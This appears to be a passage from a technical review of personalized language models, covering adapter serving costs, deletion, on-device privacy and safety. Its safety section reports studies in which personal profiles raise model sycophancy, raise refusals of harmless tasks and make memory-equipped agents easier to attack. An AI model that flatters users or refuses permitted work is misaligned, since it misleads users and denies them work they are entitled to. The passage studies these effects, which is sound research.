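In the P2P study by Tan and colleagues, fitting a LoRA to one user's history took an average of 20.44 seconds, and fitting a soft prompt took 18.78 seconds. The study's hypernetwork generated a LoRA in 0.57 seconds, but only after 27,167 seconds (about seven and a half hours) of training.

They report that this investment pays off after 1,450 users. That figure matches 27,167 / 18.78, so it compares P2P with soft prompts and treats generation as free. With the generation time included, the break-even points are:

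- compared with soft prompts: 27,167 / (18.78 − 0.57) ≈ 1,490 users
- compared with LoRAs: 27,167 / (20.44 − 0.57) ≈ 1,370 users

Both figures leave out the shared training that OPPU usually starts with. If that training took an hour, including it would lower the second figure to about 1,190.

They also assume that P2P generates one adapter per user, but in the published design the adapter can change with each request. After 36 requests from Nora, generating her adapters would have taken longer in total than fitting a LoRA once. An operator could avoid this by generating a single adapter from her summary alone, with some loss of accuracy.

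### Time per answer

Tan and colleagues also measured the average time per answer. The figures here are for their randomly chosen test users.

| What the system adds | Time per answer | Compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 ms | 1.0 |
| Per-user LoRA (OPPU) | 36 ms | 1.1 |
| Generated LoRA (P2P) | 40 ms | 1.3 |
| Two retrieved items | 45 ms | 1.4 |
| Summary and retrieved items | 67 ms | 2.1 |
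| Full history | 462 ms | 14.4 |

P2P's 40 milliseconds can't include the 570 milliseconds needed to generate an adapter. If P2P generated a new adapter for each request, it would take longer than putting the full history in the prompt.

A long history delays the response because the model has to process all of it before writing anything. An operator can save the result and reuse it, but in Llama-2-7B this takes about 0.5 MB of memory per token, so 16 tokens of history need as much memory as an OPPU adapter. Soft prompts need the same amount per vector. Ten vectors take up 82 KB in storage but about 5 MB of memory while the model is answering. Many newer models need several times less memory per token.

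Adapters slow responses more than their size suggests. A rank-64 LoRA adds about 3% to the multiplications for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but in *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026), a LoRA of this rank added 16% to Qwen3-8B's response time when the model handled one request at a time. The server multiplies by the LoRA's two thin matrices in separate small steps, and each step has a delay that hardly depends on its size. Compressing the base model's weights speeds up the base model but leaves these delays unchanged, so the LoRA added 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights.

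Merging the LoRA into the weights would remove the delays, but compressed weights can take only a limited set of values. Rounding W + BA to those values changes a weight only if the LoRA moves it more than half the distance to the next value, so a small personal adjustment can disappear. EpiLoRA instead runs the LoRA's first step at the same time as the base computation. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, this cut the time per token by 12% to 24% for models with eight or nine billion parameters.

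Reward guidance makes every token slower to generate. The method in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) runs the model twice per token, with and without the stated preference, and takes about twice as long as normal generation. PAD took two to three times as long as normal generation. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), ARGS took an average of 14 seconds per prompt, which is slow for a chat.

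Guidance can also take longer than choosing among finished answers (best-of-N sampling). *FastGuide* (2026) measured this for diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. Guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-N sampling and raised the reward of the best answer by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Reusing earlier guidance calculations made guidance 2.8 to 4.4 times faster, with a loss of at most 0.75 points.

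### Many adapters on one server

Suppose Nora, the engineer and 30 other people send requests at the same moment, each with their own LoRA. Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, describe how a server can process them together. For each adapted matrix W, it:

1. multiplies the tokens from all 32 requests by W in one operation;
2. groups the tokens by user and multiplies each group by that user's matrix A, which shrinks each token's list of numbers to the rank of the LoRA;
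3. multiplies the results by the user's matrix B and adds them to the output of the first step.

The users share the step that takes the most computation, and only their thin LoRA matrices differ. LoRAs that nobody is using stay in the computer's main memory. The server copies a LoRA to the GPU when its user sends a request. When the GPU runs out of space, the server removes the LoRA that has gone unused longest. A GPU with 10 GB to spare could hold about 1,200 OPPU adapters, although the saved state of running requests also has to fit in that memory.

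LoRAs of different ranks can also slow one another down. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) distributed them across servers by rank and demand, which reduced the number of GPUs needed by up to 50%.

According to the documentation that Kliukovkin read in November 2026, the widely used open-source engines vLLM and SGLang can load LoRAs while running and batch requests that use different ones. llama.cpp accepts a different LoRA with each request but doesn't batch such requests together. vLLM and SGLang reject module types such as (IA)³, but Scute adds support for several of these to vLLM. In Walker and Baraniuk's tests with 64 to 1,024 small adapters on one GPU, Scute handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as a server that had converted the adapters to LoRAs.

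There is less evidence about services with thousands of personal LoRAs. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many model variants. The median system used 20 adapters in its main test, and only ten were tested with 1,000 or more. Large tests often used random weights or copies of a few trained adapters.

In one commercial service with more than a thousand LoRAs for one model, the five most popular received over 70% of requests, so a server could keep those five in GPU memory. A personal LoRA serves only one user, so a service with personal LoRAs would have to copy them to the GPU far more often. Speeds measured with a few popular adapters may therefore be higher than such a service would achieve.

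### Changed preferences and deletion

If Nora starts to prefer detailed summaries, the operator's work depends on what the system stores for her.

| Stored for the user | To change a preference | To delete the personal part | Shared part that may have learned from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user LoRA or soft prompt | Retrain on newer data | Delete the module and its training data | Task LoRA or common soft prompt |
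| Attribute settings | Edit a number or sentence | Delete the settings | Attribute predictor or specialized copies |
| Reward weights | Fit them to newer choices | Delete the weights and choices | Shared rewards |
| History for a hypernetwork | Update the history and generate again | Delete the history, summary and any saved adapter | Hypernetwork |

Retraining a LoRA on everything a user has written would teach it a mixture of her old and new habits, so the operator has to decide which older items to drop. Controllable generation avoids this problem because she can change the attribute setting herself.

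Deleting a single item can take more work than changing a preference. If Nora removes a confidential report from her history, retrieval prompting can no longer use it, but her LoRA was trained on it. Further training wouldn't reliably remove what the LoRA learned from the report, so the safest course is to discard the LoRA and fit a new one to the remaining items. This would take about 20 seconds at the average speed in the P2P study.

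Deleting Nora's module also doesn't remove any influence her data had on shared components. The test users of OPPU, LINEUP and P2P had no such influence, because their data wasn't used in shared training. If Nora had been a training user, her texts would have affected the hypernetwork's weights or LINEUP's factors, and her choices would have affected LoRe's shared rewards. The only certain way to remove that influence is to retrain these components without her data.

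Training took seven and a half hours for P2P, so an operator might collect deletion requests and retrain at intervals, or train the shared parts only on people who have agreed to leave their data in. Augenstein and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a trained model, usually by capping each contribution and adding noise. They leave testing it to future work and note that operators would have to balance privacy against usefulness.

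Replacing the base model creates similar work, because a LoRA or soft prompt works only with the model it was trained with. At 20.44 seconds each, retraining a million LoRAs one after another would take about 237 days. P2P would require training a new hypernetwork, but generating the adapters would then take less than a week. Histories and written preferences could be reused unchanged.

### Privacy on the device and in the adapter

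A personal module can keep a user's data off the operator's servers. Augenstein and colleagues' hypernetwork generates a LoRA from eight examples, entirely on the phone. They consider training a LoRA on the phone infeasible because training needs far more memory than running the model. One phone model already takes up 3.2 GB of memory on devices that have 12 to 16 GB. Once the phone has its LoRA, it can delete the hypernetwork's extra parts.

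Training the hypernetwork still requires other people's data. Augenstein and colleagues propose processing that data in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server designed to hide data even from the server's operator.

Keeping a user's history on the phone doesn't protect it if someone can recover it from the adapter. Tan and colleagues warn that an attacker might reverse-engineer a P2P adapter to learn sensitive facts, but they don't measure the risk. Two experiments designed for other purposes give some idea of it.

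In *Latent Personal Memory*, LoRAs trained on people's conversations answered 44% of multiple-choice questions about those people correctly, though some of those answers must have been guesses. Anyone with a copy of such a LoRA could ask it the same questions. In the CoPe study, a person's own texts had a higher average reward under that person's adapter than under other people's. An attacker with a set of adapters and an anonymous text might be able to work out who wrote it. The attack could be much weaker on texts the adapters weren't trained on.

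Neither experiment tested whether a text could be extracted word for word. A developer could test this by adding an invented phone number to a user's history and checking whether the personalized model completes it.

A module's size limits how much it can reveal about a user. LINEUP's 16-byte code can hold about 16 characters of plain text, while an OPPU adapter can hold over eight million. The small code might still reveal a trait. LINEUP also needs the user's history or scores computed from it, so the small code protects the user only if the operator protects that data too.

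### How current assistants personalize

Deployed assistants mostly personalize responses through text in the prompt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, according to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic documentation cited in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes user profiles and retrieved memories as the two dominant components of personalization.

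LoRAs are also in commercial use. Kliukovkin found that Amazon's SageMaker lets customers attach them to a shared base model, and Augenstein and colleagues report that Android supports them for the phone's built-in model. The infrastructure for per-user LoRAs therefore exists, but this isn't evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude uses them.

Personalization through memory can also change how people behave. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model personalized with their earlier conversations or an intake survey. Their attitudes and behavior when seeking advice and sharing information differed from those of people who used an unpersonalized model.

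### Safety, accuracy and flattery

Training a model on a user's preferences can damage its unrelated abilities. Dong and colleagues call this a "personalization tax." They trained reward models on individual users' choices and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. None of the four personalized methods in their summary, including VPL and a reward-model version of P-RLHF, avoided the tax.

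A likely reason is that a person's choices between summaries contain no evidence about when a model should refuse a request. The test only ranked existing answers, so it can't show how often a model guided by these rewards would give a dangerous answer.

Most other safety tests put the user's information in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models a profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. On average, personal information worsened sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) by 61.7%, irrelevant references to the user by 45.9%, and the narrowing of recommendations by 41.7%. Profiles also reduced accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers didn't depend on the user.

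Personalization is meant to narrow the options somewhat, so Wang and colleagues also counted missing options that would have been useful to the user. Their sycophancy score is harder to interpret because it measures how far an answer moves toward the user's preferences compared with a general answer, and some of that movement may be appropriate.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, avoid this problem by counting agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different person, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any personal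 conversation in the prompt.

A personal reward trained on a user's choices could also favor flattery, including support for the user when they are in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, visitors voted for the more agreeable of two answers in 28% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20%. But the gap widened from 9 to 23 percentage points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

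Personal information can make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks without information about the user, 38.1% with a short biography, and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. Refusals of harmful tasks also tended to rise.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that personas affected refusals less as models became more capable. They tested only demographic personas on three text-classification tasks, so disclosing an illness could still have a large effect on refusals when a capable model carries out tasks for a user.

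Stored memories can have the opposite effect and make a model comply with harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, attacks succeeded more often against agents with memories, even though the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in systems that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract memories. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by storing Nora's preferences in general terms, but her summaries might then suit her less well.

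A LoRA might have similar effects to a profile in the prompt. To find out, a developer would have to run these tests on the same model with and without the user's LoRA.

### Limits on what a preference can change

One way to limit a personal reward is to subtract a safety cost from it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for rewards in general. Added to the ARGS score, the cost gives each candidate token v

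score(v) = log P(v) + w × [r(v) − λ × cost(v)],

where w is the weight of the guidance and λ sets how much safety counts against the reward. The method calibrates λ instead of leaving a developer to tune it by hand.

With personal rewards, the right λ depends on the user. Suppose an unsafe continuation has a cost of 2 and a personal reward of 3. At λ = 2, the bracket equals −1, so guidance makes the continuation less likely. For a user whose rewards are on twice the scale, the reward is 6 and the bracket equals 2, so guidance makes it more likely. The operator would therefore have to put all users' rewards on a common scale before applying the penalty.

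Named attributes make it simpler to limit what users can change. An operator can let Nora set length and complexity but not harmlessness. The settings she can change still have side effects, so the operator needs to test refusals at both ends of each scale.
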